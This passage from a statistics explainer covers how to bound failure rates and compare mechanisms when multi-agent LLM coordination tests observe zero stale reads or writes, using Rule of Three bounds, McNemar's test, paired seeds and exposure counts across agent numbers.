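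Haiku seemed safe for the same reason in a different experiment. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, has a component that runs all the tool calls from one turn in parallel, so they can take effect in the wrong order. Khan gave the models a five-step task that started with creating a database and ended with sending live traffic to it. GPT-4o-mini issued several calls at once in all 30 of its turns, and the simulated effects occurred out of order in 22 of them. Haiku issued one call per turn for 60 turns, and nothing went wrong. The models did behave differently, but the component is no safer for Haiku, because a later version of Haiku that issued several calls at once would run into the same fault.

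Khan then replaced the component with one that runs the calls in sequence, and none of the 33 turns with several calls went wrong. By the Rule of Three, the 95% upper bound on the pooled failure rate is 9.1%. Only three of those turns used Llama 3.2, so the exact bound for that model is 63%.

### Fifteen bounds at once

Giving each cell its own bound avoids the problem of averages, but more bounds make it more likely that at least one is too low. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and the backend comparison has 15 cells. If every cell's true failure rate is just above 3/n, at least one bound will be too low about 54% of the time. As with several kinds of failure, the remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of bounds. With 15 cells, the numerator rises from 3 to about 5.7, and the bound for PostgreSQL with four agents rises from 0.14% to 0.26%.

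The exception is a table in which all 15 cells are clean. If even one cell had a failure rate above 3/n, it would produce a failure at least 95% of the time, so a fully clean table would occur at most 5% of the time. The tester can therefore claim the ordinary 3/n bound for all 15 cells together with 95% confidence, but only if they decided in advance to make no claim about individual cells unless every cell was clean. Most testers would also have reported bounds for the clean cells in a mixed table, so they should use 5.7 instead of 3.

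### How many failures separate two systems

If two systems have the same failure rate and the same number of trials, each failure is equally likely to occur in either one. The probability that all k failures occur in the system the tester suspected beforehand is therefore about (1/2)^k. A two-sided test also counts the outcome in which all k occur in the other system, which doubles the p-value.

| Failures in one system, none in the other | One-sided p-value | Two-sided p-value |
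|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 3.1% |

When one system has zero failures, the other must have at least five for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, or six in a two-sided test. These thresholds are the same for all samples of 25 or more trials per system.

The number of failures needed for a significant difference changes when the samples are unequal. In a comparison of GPT-4o-mini with Haiku, 78% of the logs come from GPT-4o-mini, so most failures would occur with GPT-4o-mini even if the failure rates were equal. Two failures with Haiku and none with GPT-4o-mini would be significant in a one-sided test, but if Haiku had none, it would take 12 failures with GPT-4o-mini.

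The backend comparison could easily have missed a real difference. If S-Bus never failed and PostgreSQL failed at the upper bound of 0.0045%, PostgreSQL would average three failures in 66,960 attempts and would reach five only about 18% of the time.

### Locking and snapshot isolation with GPT-4o

The second preprint also compares mechanisms in a table, and some but not all of its cells show zero observed failures. Khan used AutoGen, another agent framework, to run GPT-4o agents on three workloads. In one, an editor and a reviewer both read a document and then write to it. In another, a reporter files a ticket, a triager sets its priority and an engineer resolves it. In the third, a planner writes a plan and an executor carries it out.

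Each workload ran without protection, with locking and with snapshot isolation. Snapshot isolation checks whether what an agent has read has changed, but only when the agent writes. Each combination had 100 sessions, 900 in total. The table gives the number of sessions with a stale read.

| Workload | No protection | Snapshot isolation | Locking | Bound for locking, per session | Bound for locking, per exposed session |
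|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Editor and reviewer | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3% | 3% |
| Reporter, triager and engineer | 33 | 3 | 0 | 3% | 9% |
| Planner and executor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3% | none |

Khan reports an interval of 0 to 0 for every cell with no failures, because he uses the bootstrap, which always gives that interval for such cells. The Rule of Three gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate in each of them. This rises to 5.2% if the bounds for all nine cells are to hold simultaneously.

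The last column corrects for exposure, using the share of unprotected sessions that had a stale read. The planner and executor take turns, so they had almost no opportunity for a stale read. An earlier unprotected run of the same workload produced one stale read in 100 sessions. Locking's zero on this workload is therefore almost no evidence that locking prevents stale reads.

The ticket workload produced three failures with snapshot isolation and none with locking, a difference that could be due to chance (the one-sided p-value is 12%). The session records provide better evidence than the counts. In all three failures, the reporter wrote the ticket twice, and the triager read the first version and handed over without writing anything. Snapshot isolation checks an agent's reads only when the agent writes, so it never checked the triager's. This is a real weakness, and Khan recommends a stricter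 version that also checks agents that only read.

All these stale-read counts come from GPT-4o. Khan repeated the 900 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only to measure costs.

### Zero failures and unfinished work

Locking had zero observed failures because it silently discarded an agent's operation whenever the agent couldn't get a lock. In the workload with an editor and a reviewer, both locking and snapshot isolation prevented every stale read but discarded the reviewer's contribution in all 100 sessions. A comparison therefore has to report completed work alongside failures.

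In an earlier test with 700 scripted sessions, locking dropped 285 operations and snapshot isolation aborted 145. Khan gives these as 40.7% and 20.7%, and later describes the 40.7% as a share of operations. But both percentages are the counts divided by 700 sessions, and many sessions contained several operations, so the true shares of operations must be lower.

The protection against withdrawn plans also reduced the amount of finished work. It kept the executor's result in every session with Haiku, in 84.5% with GPT-4o-mini and in 55.5% with Llama 3.2. Removing a result is correct when its plan has been withdrawn, but someone choosing a language model would want to know that nearly half of the Llama sessions ended without a result. Khan found that the monitoring program in the *S-Bus* experiment also lowered the share of successful commits, by 2.1 percentage points when agents shared four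 records and by 47.2 points when they shared 12.

Zero observed failures can also be more convincing when agents still complete their work. In Workload-B, agents reread the data and retried when S-Bus rejected a write. They completed 638 commits with the check on and 639 with it off, so the check prevented stale writes with almost no change in the number of commits.

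## What paired seeds add

A tester can run two mechanisms on the same seeds. Each seed then produces a pair of runs, one per mechanism, with the same task and some of the same chance events. Simulation researchers call this technique *common random numbers*. It prevents one mechanism from looking better because it happened to get easier tasks, and it can reveal smaller differences than the same number of unpaired runs.

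Each pair consists of two whole runs. Individual attempts can't be paired, because once one mechanism rejects a write and the agent retries, the 17th attempt in one run no longer corresponds to the 17th in the other. In this section, n is therefore the number of seeds, and a run fails if any of its attempts fails.

### What a seed can fix

A seed determines whatever the harness draws from its own random generator, which can include the task, the starting data, the order in which scripted clients send requests, and simulated faults such as a crash after the tenth write. The harness needs a separate generator for each of these. If it has only one, a mechanism that waits a random time before each retry draws extra numbers from it, and from then on the paired runs have different faults.

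The seed usually has no effect on a hosted language model, which runs on the provider's computers. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, whose study appears below, used an Anthropic interface that accepts no seed and whose output can vary even at temperature 0. Response times also vary, which affects the order in which agents read and write.

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which four agents received arithmetic tasks and a data store, without being told that they shared it. A seed determined which agent got which task, but each agent took its next step as soon as the harness had processed its previous one. In one run, an agent saved its answer, 52, and five seconds later another agent saved 77 under the same name, which erased the 52. If the first agent's model had replied six seconds later, the 52 would have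 replaced the 77. Repeating the run with the same seed could therefore produce either result.

For an extension, Abrahamsson and colleagues added a barrier scheduler to one of their two implementations. A barrier makes every agent finish a step before any agent starts the next. This makes runs more comparable but removes some of the timing variation that causes conflicts in real use.

Differences in response time can distort a comparison even when both sides use the same tasks. In Exp. Sequential, Khan ran the same tasks on the same server with the agents working either in parallel or one after another. Sixteen agents took 5.53 seconds in parallel and 99.09 seconds in sequence, 17.9 times as long. If each agent had needed the same time in both conditions, the ratio could not have exceeded 16. The ratios for four and eight agents, 4.17 and 8.72, also exceed the number of agents. Perhaps the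 model replied more slowly during the sequential runs, or the agents had more text to read. Alternating between the two conditions would reduce the effect of a slow period at the provider.

Replaying recorded sessions avoids most of these problems. In his second preprint, Khan replayed the same sessions with and without protection against withdrawn plans, so both versions received identical text from the model. But a recording can't show how an agent would respond to a rejection that didn't occur in the original session.

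### Why shared chance events help

Suppose a tester measures how long each run takes and calls the two times A and B. The variance of their difference is

Var(A − B) = Var A + Var B − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance of the two mechanisms' times, Cov(A, B), is positive when seeds that slow one mechanism also tend to slow the other. Subtracting one time from the other on each seed then cancels part of the variation.

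If both times have a standard deviation of 10 seconds, each variance is 100. With separate seeds, the covariance is zero and the difference has a variance of 200. With shared seeds and a correlation of 0.8, the covariance is 0.8 × 10 × 10 = 80, and the variance of the difference is 200 − 160 = 40. The tester needs only a fifth as many runs for the same precision. With 100 seeds, the standard error of the average difference falls from 1.41 seconds to 0.63. A true difference of two seconds would be 3.2 standard errors in the paired test but only 1.4 in the unpaired one, which chance could easily produce.

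The gain from pairing depends entirely on how the two mechanisms' results correlate across seeds. With zero correlation, pairing leaves the variance of their difference unchanged, and if seeds that slow down one mechanism speed up the other, pairing increases it.

The same formula applies to failures if a failed run counts as 1 and a clean run as 0. The covariance is then the probability that both mechanisms fail on a seed, minus the product of their failure rates. If one mechanism never fails, both terms are zero, so pairing can't reduce the variance.

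### McNemar's test

For paired passes and failures, the tester sorts the seeds into four groups:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| A passes | a | b |
| A fails | c | d |

Mechanisms A and B run on the same n seeds. Only A fails on c of them, only B fails on b, and both fail on d. A's failure rate is therefore (c + d)/n and B's is (b + d)/n. The difference is (c − b)/n, because the seeds on which both fail cancel out. Only the discordant pairs, where one mechanism fails and the other passes, affect the difference.

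If the two mechanisms are equally reliable, each discordant pair is equally likely to favor either one, so McNemar's exact test treats the b + c discordant pairs as tosses of a fair coin. The two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. It equals twice the probability of getting min(b, c) or fewer heads in b + c tosses, capped at 1.

Shen and colleagues used the same calculation to compare memory systems. Their pairs share a scenario and a model instead of a seed, and each side of a pair is a count of unsafe actions in ten trials. Graphiti, another system that returned revoked rules, had more unsafe actions than mem0 in 10 of the 81 pairs and fewer in 7, with 64 ties (p = 0.629). As they point out, the 17 discordant pairs would have had to split at least 13 to 4 for the difference to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

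They also compared mem0 with itself, changing only the setting that makes it return expired records. Returning them led to more unsafe actions in 39 pairs and fewer in none, which gives a p-value of about 4 × 10^-12.

Pairing also deals with one kind of dependence between trials. A scenario that is difficult for every model produces a cluster of failures, but it is equally difficult for both sides of each pair, so it doesn't favour either one. But a fault that affects only one side, such as a wrong setting in every run of one mechanism, would still look like a difference between the mechanisms.

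### When one or both mechanisms never fail

If neither mechanism fails, there are no discordant pairs, and the p-value is 1 however many seeds the tester used. Pairing also leaves the bound on the difference in failure rates at about 3/n. Suppose B never fails and A fails at rate p. The probability of observing no failures is then (1 − p)^n, whether or not B ran on the same seeds as A. Strong evidence that the two mechanisms fail together would rule out this case, but a record without failures doesn't provide it.

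If only A fails, each of its failures forms a discordant pair, and the two-sided p-value for c failures is 2^(1−c). An unpaired comparison gives almost the same p-value when few runs fail. With pairing, significance at the 5% level still requires six failures.

With very few seeds, pairing can weaken the test. Suppose A fails on all five seeds and B on none. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.063. Fisher's exact test, which treats the runs as two separate samples of five, gives 0.008 because five failures among ten runs would rarely all fall in one sample by chance.

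Pairing makes the comparison of failures more precise only when both mechanisms sometimes fail on the same seeds. The table shows four possible results with 100 seeds. The unpaired p-values are for the same counts in independent samples of 100.

| A's failures | B's failures | Both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Paired p-value | Unpaired p-value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
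| 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.029 |
| 20 | 12 | 2 | 18 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.18 |

The last two rows have the same failure rates. Pairing makes no difference when the failures overlap only as much as we would expect by chance, but it gives strong evidence that A is worse when B fails only on seeds where A also fails.

### Uses of pairing after a test without failures

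Shared seeds make it more likely that two mechanisms faced the same opportunities to fail. With separate seeds, one mechanism might have had no failures because its tasks happened to cause fewer conflicts. Even with shared seeds, the runs diverge once one mechanism makes an agent wait or retry, so the tester should still count the conflicts under each mechanism.

Pairing is more useful for outcomes that do vary, such as the number of conflicts, retries or seconds per run. Two mechanisms can both prevent every stale write while one makes the agents repeat far more work. The variance formula applies to these outcomes, and a few dozen pairs may be enough to detect the difference.

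Paired comparisons can also cancel measurement errors. Khan tested a program that scans a model's messages for references to records that the server would otherwise miss. It raised the share of reads in the S-Bus log by 0.18 percentage points, with an interval of 0.13 to 0.24. Agents exaggerate which records they used, but Khan expects that bias to cancel in a paired comparison, so he considers this difference more reliable than the overall share of 99.8%. The bias cancels only if the program doesn't change how agents report their reads.

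Finally, a tester can run the protected mechanism on the seeds where the control arm failed. If the seeds recreate the conflicts exactly, every such run is an exposure, but with a hosted model, many of the conflicts may not happen again.

The tester can rerun the control arm on the seeds where it failed to estimate how many would produce a failure again. Suppose it failed on 60 seeds and fails again on 45 of them. If the protected mechanism passes all 60, only about 45 of those runs were exposures, and the bound per exposure is 3/45, or 6.7%, instead of 3/60, or 5%. This calculation treats the 75% repeat rate as exact, but it is only an estimate.

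Without that second control run, a mechanism that does nothing can look effective, because some seeds that failed the first time by chance will pass the second time without help.

### The cost of sharing seeds

Two mechanisms that share seeds don't provide independent samples. Suppose each passes 100 shared seeds, so the Rule of Three bounds each one's failure rate at 3%. If their outcomes were independent, the tester could count 200 trials and bound their average failure rate at 1.5%. But if the same seeds would make both mechanisms fail, the second 100 runs add no information about the average, and its bound stays at 3%.

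A record without failures can't show which of these cases applies, so a cautious tester should count seeds instead of runs when combining the results.

Sharing seeds also means testing fewer of them. In 200 runs, a paired test covers 100 seeds and an unpaired test covers 200. If a dangerous order of reads and writes occurs on one seed in 150, the paired test has about a 49% chance of including it, compared with about 74% for the unpaired test. Separate seeds are therefore better for finding rare failures that could affect either mechanism. Shared seeds are still better for measuring differences in delay or retries.

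### Khan's backends shared tasks, not seeds

Khan mentions no shared seeds, so the three-way comparison of S-Bus, PostgreSQL and Redis appears to have been paired only by task. A seed would not have controlled the timing of real requests anyway.

This doesn't affect the comparison of failures, because there were no discordant pairs. But the backends shared tasks, so the 1,350 runs may provide fewer than 1,350 independent chances to find a weakness common to all three.

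The original timings show a clear difference between S-Bus and Redis even without pairing. With four agents, runs averaged 104.9 milliseconds on S-Bus and 188.9 on Redis, with standard deviations of 16.2 and 33.6. If the 90 runs on each backend are independent, the 84-millisecond difference has a standard error of 3.9 milliseconds. Pairing would reduce that to 2.4 if the paired run times had a correlation of 0.8.

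Pairing could have helped in the rerun with Rust adapters, where Khan says throughput with 16 or more agents was the same within statistical noise. Comparing the backends task by task would have removed the variation between tasks and might have revealed a small difference.

He also describes the 959 trials of Exp. ORI-Isolation as "paired". The check was on in 479 trials and off in 480, so they could form at most 479 pairs. The median times were 131 and 38 seconds, and the published ranges don't overlap, so again the result doesn't depend on pairing.

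### How much equivalent configurations can differ

In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) measured how far apart two mechanisms can score when neither has any effect. They originally tested whether agents do better when they can learn from one another's failures, found no detectable effect, and then examined how much their results varied for other reasons.

The study used the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer by using software tools. The benchmark determines success from the final state of the shop's database. Claude Haiku 4.5 played both the agent and the customer at temperature 0.

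Each mechanism ran 100 tasks twice. If the first trial of a task failed, the harness saved the agent's last three actions in a store. The *pull* mechanism added a summary of these actions to the agent's instructions before the second trial. The *intercept* mechanism warned the agent whenever it repeated a saved action. The baseline did not use the store.

The store was empty during the first trial, so none of the mechanisms could help or interfere. Yet the baseline succeeded on 21 tasks where intercept failed, and intercept succeeded on 11 where the baseline failed, a gap of 10 percentage points. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then repeated the experiment with what they call a second seed, using the same tasks and changing only the model's output, which was generated afresh. This time each succeeded on 13 tasks where the other failed, so the gap was zero.

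| First-trial comparison | First run | Second run | Both runs combined | 95% interval, combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline minus intercept | +10 | 0 | +5 | −2 to +12 |
| Pull minus intercept | +18 | −3 | +7.5 | −1 to +15 |

The 18-point gap had a p-value of 0.012 after correction for three comparisons, so a tester who stopped after the first run could have published it as a real effect. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy first suspected that pull changed the agent's behaviour even with an empty store, but withdrew that explanation when the gap disappeared.

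The two large gaps in the first run are not independent evidence, because both involve intercept, which succeeded on only 44% of its first trials, compared with 54% for the baseline and 62% for pull. Intercept's low rate may have been bad luck, or the hosted model may have behaved differently while those trials ran, which matching the tasks doesn't protect against.

According to a code inspection, the baseline and intercept had equivalent settings. In a separate check of 10 tasks, all 40 parts of the opening requests were byte-for-byte identical across the three mechanisms. The conversations diverged once the simulated customer had produced its first message.

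The results also show how much pairing by task helps with a hosted model. The first run's success rates and discordant pairs imply a correlation of about 0.37 between the baseline and intercept, well below the 0.8 in the timing example. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement requires 249 tasks in a paired test and 388 per mechanism in an unpaired one. For a 5-point improvement, the numbers are 1,003 and 1,565. The public retail set has 114 tasks, fewer than any of these tests requires.

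Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then compared their results with ten improvements reported in eight papers on systems with several agents or shared memory. Seven of the improvements were below 12 points, the upper limit for the combined gap between the baseline and intercept. One was between 12 and 15 points, and two were above 15. They present the comparison as a reason to run paired tests, not as a verdict on those papers, because the ten results involve different models, tasks and sample sizes, and one measures text similarity instead of success.

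Even with that caveat, the comparison is easy to misread, because much of the 12-point limit comes from having only 100 tasks per run. When two equivalent configurations disagree on 29% of tasks, as they did over both runs, the gap between their scores has a standard error of 5.4 points and will fall within about 11 points of zero in 95% of runs. With 1,000 tasks, it would fall within about 3.3 points just as often, so a published 6-point improvement could be well supported if the test was large enough.

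The noise also varied between settings. The gaps were all zero for Haiku on 30 of the benchmark's airline tasks, but ranged from 3.3 to 20 points for the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 retail tasks. Repeating a single mechanism on 30 tasks gave gaps of 0 to 3.3 points. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy conclude that the model's own randomness contributes at most 3 points, but they are too confident in that limit, since one task out of 30 is 3.3 points.

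### Scoring only trials where coordination was active

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy recommend *coordination-active* scoring, a separate score for trials in which the coordination mechanism could have had an effect. In their experiment, it includes only the second trial of tasks whose first trial failed under both mechanisms being compared, so that both stores contained an earlier failure. The ordinary score remains useful for deciding whether to deploy a whole system, but it mixes these trials with others that the mechanism could not have affected.

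| Comparison | Tasks | Success rates | Discordant pairs | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pull and intercept | 29 | 28% and 28% | 5 to 5 | 1.00 |
| Pull and baseline | 28 | 14% and 29% | 2 to 6 | 0.29 |
| Intercept and baseline | 35 | 20% and 34% | 6 to 11 | 0.33 |

Both mechanisms did worse than the baseline, but neither difference is significant, and the samples are very small. With eight discordant pairs, only a split of 8 to 0 would be significant at the 5% level. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy therefore describe the result as no detectable effect rather than as proof that the mechanisms don't work.

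Some failures also go away on their own. The baseline failed all of these tasks at the first trial, then succeeded on 29% to 34% of them at the second with no help in between. A tester who replayed only the failed tasks with a new mechanism, without rerunning the baseline, could have credited the mechanism with fixing about a third of them.

The 30 Sonnet tasks show why the empty-store trials belong in a separate column. On the first trials, when the store was empty and the mechanism was inactive, pull's success rate was about 17 points below the baseline's. On the second trials, pull succeeded 73% of the time and the baseline 50%. Since a gap of about 17 points appeared while the mechanism was inactive, a 23-point difference on 30 tasks is weak evidence that pull helps. The difference, with a p-value of 0.039, is also not significant after correction for three comparisons.

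Coordination-active scoring follows the same principle as counting exposures for a zero-failure bound, but it can still include trials where the mechanism had no effect. Intercept gives a warning only if an action exactly matches a stored one. A stored failure to cancel one order produces no warning when the agent tries to cancel another, even if both attempts fail for the same reason. Some "active" trials may therefore have contained no warning.

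The rule for choosing active trials should depend only on conditions that existed before the mechanism could affect the run. The failed first trials meet this requirement because the store was still empty. Selecting runs by their number of conflicts would not meet it. A mechanism that makes agents retry can create more conflicts, and the two mechanisms would then be scored on different seeds.

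## Comparing zero counts across agent counts

A larger group of agents makes more attempts in each run, so its bound per attempt is lower even if the group is no safer. In the comparison of three backends, Khan ran every cell 90 times, and each agent made six attempts per run. The table gives the Rule of Three bounds for one backend. The bound per agent counts each agent in each run as one trial.

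| Agent count (N) | Attempts | Bound per attempt | Agents × runs | Bound per agent | Bound per run |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 2,160 | 0.139% | 360 | 0.83% | 3.3% |
| 8 | 4,320 | 0.069% | 720 | 0.42% | 3.3% |
| 16 | 8,640 | 0.035% | 1,440 | 0.21% | 3.3% |
| 32 | 17,280 | 0.017% | 2,880 | 0.10% | 3.3% |
| 64 | 34,560 | 0.0087% | 5,760 | 0.052% | 3.3% |

On a graph, the falling bound per attempt could easily pass for evidence that the backend gets safer as the group grows.

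### Per attempt, per agent or per run

If each attempt fails independently with probability p, a run with k attempts contains at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

With four agents, p is at most 0.139% and k is 24, so the failure probability of a whole run is at most 3.3%. With 64 agents, p is at most 0.0087% and k is 384, which gives the same bound for a run. Setting k to 6 converts the bound per attempt into the bound per agent. To convert a run's failure probability P back to p, a tester can calculate p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/k).

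These conversions assume independent attempts, so the bound per attempt may first need the design effect.

The right unit depends on what a failure would damage. Someone who maintains the stored data needs the rate per attempt to estimate how many stale records to expect. The rate per agent is useful when each agent serves a different customer. If one stale write would spoil the whole job, the rate per run matters most.

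Comparing agent counts also requires deciding what to hold fixed. Suppose a job needs 384 writes, and a team can have four agents make 96 each or 64 agents make six each. Under the per-attempt bounds, the chance of at least one stale write could be as high as 41% with four agents but only 3.3% with 64. The team shouldn't choose the larger group for that reason, because the gap comes entirely from the number of attempts in the test.

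Developers of AI models also report zeros in incompatible units. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results in their safety reports. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 4.9% chance of solving a task within five attempts and a 26% chance within 30. A count of unsolved tasks therefore can't replace a count of attempts in the Rule of Three.

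### Conflicts also change with the agent count

Larger groups may also create more conflicts per attempt. In half of Exp. SCALE, agents competed for one shared record. Each agent made 100 attempts per run, and Khan did three runs at each agent count, so a cell with N agents has 300 × N attempts. Multiplying this total by the cell's published conflict rate gives the number of exposures.

| Agent count (N) | Attempts on the shared record | Conflict rate | Conflicts | Bound per conflict |
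|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 1,200 | 67.6% | 811 | 0.37% |
| 8 | 2,400 | 79.0% | 1,896 | 0.16% |
| 16 | 4,800 | 86.9% | 4,171 | 0.072% |
| 32 | 9,600 | 87.0% | 8,352 | 0.036% |
| 64 | 19,200 | 74.7% | 14,342 | 0.021% |

The published bound for the whole experiment is 0.004%, about 92 times lower than the bound of 0.37% per conflict with four agents and five times lower than the bound per conflict with 64 agents. A reader who plans to run four agents on shared data should use the 0.37% bound.

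The conflict rate rises until N = 16, stays level and then falls. Khan attributes the fall to queueing. S-Bus handles writes one at a time, so when 64 agents send them at once, the queue spaces them out and fewer collide. If so, the 74.7% is partly a result of using a small server with two virtual processors, and a faster machine might have a higher conflict rate at N = 64. Testers should therefore measure exposure at every agent count instead of assuming that it grows with N.

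Each agent count also had only three runs. If each run counts as one trial, the exact upper bound is 63% in every cell, however many conflicts its runs contained.

### A row of zeros has no slope

Zero failures at all five agent counts are consistent with a failure rate that rises, falls or stays the same as N increases. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) shows how a row of zeros can mislead, because it compares test results with calculated probabilities. It varied the depth of a barrier in simulated workflows with random scheduling. Every workflow succeeded at depth one, and none succeeded at the other depths tested. At depth two the true chance of success was 1 in 70, but none of the 256 trials succeeded, which happens about 2.5% of the time. The Rule of Three would have given an upper bound of 1.17% on the success rate, below the true 1.43%, so this was one of the rare cases in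 which a one-sided 95% bound is wrong.

A tester can combine evidence from different agent counts only by assuming a curve that connects their failure rates. The tester first chooses the shape of the curve, leaving one constant unknown, then multiplies the rate in each cell by the number of attempts and adds the results to get the expected number of failures in the whole test. Setting this total to 3 gives the highest value of the constant consistent with zero observed failures.

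For one backend, a cell has 540 × N attempts. If the failure rate is a × N for some constant a, the expected number of failures is

540a × (4² + 8² + 16² + 32² + 64²) = 2,946,240a

Setting this to 3 gives a = 1.02 × 10^-6, so the bound is 4.1 × 10^-6 with four agents and 6.5 × 10^-5 with 64. If the rate is a/N instead, N cancels and each cell contributes 540a, for a total of 2,700a. The bound is then 2.8 × 10^-4 with four agents and 1.7 × 10^-5 with 64.

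| Agent count (N) | No assumption | Constant rate | Rate never falls as N rises | Rate proportional to N | Rate proportional to 1/N |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 1.4 × 10^-3 | 4.5 × 10^-5 | 4.5 × 10^-5 | 4.1 × 10^-6 | 2.8 × 10^-4 |
| 8 | 6.9 × 10^-4 | 4.5 × 10^-5 | 4.6 × 10^-5 | 8.1 × 10^-6 | 1.4 × 10^-4 |
| 16 | 3.5 × 10^-4 | 4.5 × 10^-5 | 5.0 × 10^-5 | 1.6 × 10^-5 | 6.9 × 10^-5 |
| 32 | 1.7 × 10^-4 | 4.5 × 10^-5 | 5.8 × 10^-5 | 3.3 × 10^-5 | 3.5 × 10^-5 |
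| 64 | 8.7 × 10^-5 | 4.5 × 10^-5 | 8.7 × 10^-5 | 6.5 × 10^-5 | 1.7 × 10^-5 |

All the columns use the same 66,960 attempts without a failure, but the bound for four agents varies by a factor of about 340. The lowest value comes from assuming that larger groups fail more often, which makes the 34,560 failure-free attempts with 64 agents strong evidence that four agents rarely fail. A steeper increase would lower the bound further, to 3.0 × 10^-7 if the rate grew with the square of N.

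The "never falls" column assumes the least about the shape of the curve, only that larger groups are at least as dangerous as smaller ones. Under that assumption, a tester can pool each cell with all the cells for larger groups. The drop in conflicts at N = 64 is a reason to doubt even this assumption.

A tester can partly replace a guessed curve with a measured one. In Exp. SCALE, if a stale write had the same chance of passing the check at every agent count, the failure rate per attempt would be proportional to the measured conflict rate. That would justify the pooled bound of 0.010% per conflict, but the experiment did not test whether the chance was the same.

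An assumption about what happens after a failure can greatly change what a zero count shows. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies a different kind of evaluation, which tests whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several stages. The tester starts the agent at each stage and records whether it gets through. Suppose it fails all ten attempts at each of four stages. If each failure during the whole task sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports a claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that claim for only ten attempts.

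### Why a bound stops at the tested agent counts

The zeros at N = 64 give no bound for N = 128, because the test included no trials with 128 agents. Applying the N = 64 bound to 128 agents requires assuming that the failure rate is no higher with 128. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues face the same problem when they apply results from prepared stages to real use. They call the assumption they need a "transport assumption" and point out that the test doesn't check it.

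Experiments with language models give good reasons to be cautious about this. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated groups whose members repeatedly met in pairs and each chose one of two words. Both gained points if their choices matched. To simulate large groups with less computation, the researchers first recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given its memory of earlier meetings.

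Individual agents based on Llama 3.1 preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A tester who tried only groups of two to five would have missed this reversal, and one who tried only groups of four and eight would have seen it but not known at which size it began.

The group size at which the outcome became certain varied from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Large groups of Llama agents sometimes failed to settle on one word when choosing between "old" and "young", and small groups of Qwen agents failed in a few runs with "husband" and "wife". These results undermine the idea that behaviour changes smoothly or in only one direction as agents are added, though they come from word games and don't predict how storage software behaves.

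A nearly perfect score can also fall when the number of agents doubles. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents had to exchange information to finish their tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pipeline efficiency fell from 99.8% with ten agents to 73.2% with 20. The paper suggests that agents struggled to answer requests and submit finished work in time, since episodes stayed the same length.

When agents share data, adding more of them can cause new failures because there are more possible interactions. Four agents form 6 pairs, 64 form 2,016 and 128 form 8,128. Suppose each pair has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure during a run. With four agents, about 0.06% of runs would fail, so there would be a 95% chance of seeing no failures in 90 runs. With 64 agents, 18% of runs would fail. If pairs cause failures independently, the bound of 3.3% per run at N = 64 becomes about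 13% at N = 128. If a failure needs three agents, doubling the group from 64 to 128 multiplies the possible combinations by about eight, compared with about four for pairs.

Agents can also run out of retries. By default, S-Bus lets an agent try a write five times. If tries conflict independently, the conflict rates in Exp. SCALE imply that all five fail for 14% of writes with four agents, 31% with eight, and 50% with 16 or 32. With 64 agents, the share falls to 23%. Khan therefore warns that five tries are too few for more than eight agents on shared data. By his formula, succeeding 95% of the time takes 8 tries with four agents and 22 with 32 agents, although he prints 28 instead of 22.

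A write that runs out of tries is lost work, not an accepted stale write, so the zero count doesn't include it. But it can lead to a stale write later. Khan recommends that the agent wait and then start a new session. If the new session has an empty log but the agent still remembers what it read in the old one, S-Bus can't check those earlier reads. A small group would rarely reach this situation, so a test with four agents could easily miss it.

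Longer runs create a similar risk. S-Bus deletes log entries after an expiry time, which Khan set to exceed the length of each experiment. Runs on S-Bus took 11.5 times as long with 64 scripted clients as with four. An operator who adds agents without changing the expiry time could lose entries during a run, and the check would then miss stale writes based on them.

Excluding runs because of timeouts can also remove the runs that a tester most needs. Khan excluded runs with a timeout of more than 30 seconds, an unhealthy server or fewer than half the steps finished, which together made up under 2% of the total. If one request in 10,000 times out, the timeout rule excludes 0.24% of runs with 24 requests but 3.8% of runs with 384. The share of runs excluded can therefore be higher at large N than it is overall. The excluded runs may also be the ones in which the system was under most strain.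 The backend comparison seems unaffected, because its totals match the full number of planned runs.

Khan's machine-checked proof covers any agent count, but only for a model of S-Bus, not for the running program. He recommends S-Bus for at most 32 agents, even though he observed no stale writes when he tested it with 64.

### Dividing the runs between agent counts

A tester who wants similar bounds at every agent count has to choose first between bounds per run and bounds per attempt. Equal numbers of runs give equal bounds per run, so Khan's 90 runs in each cell were a sensible choice for claims about whole jobs. Smaller groups need more runs to give equal bounds per attempt.

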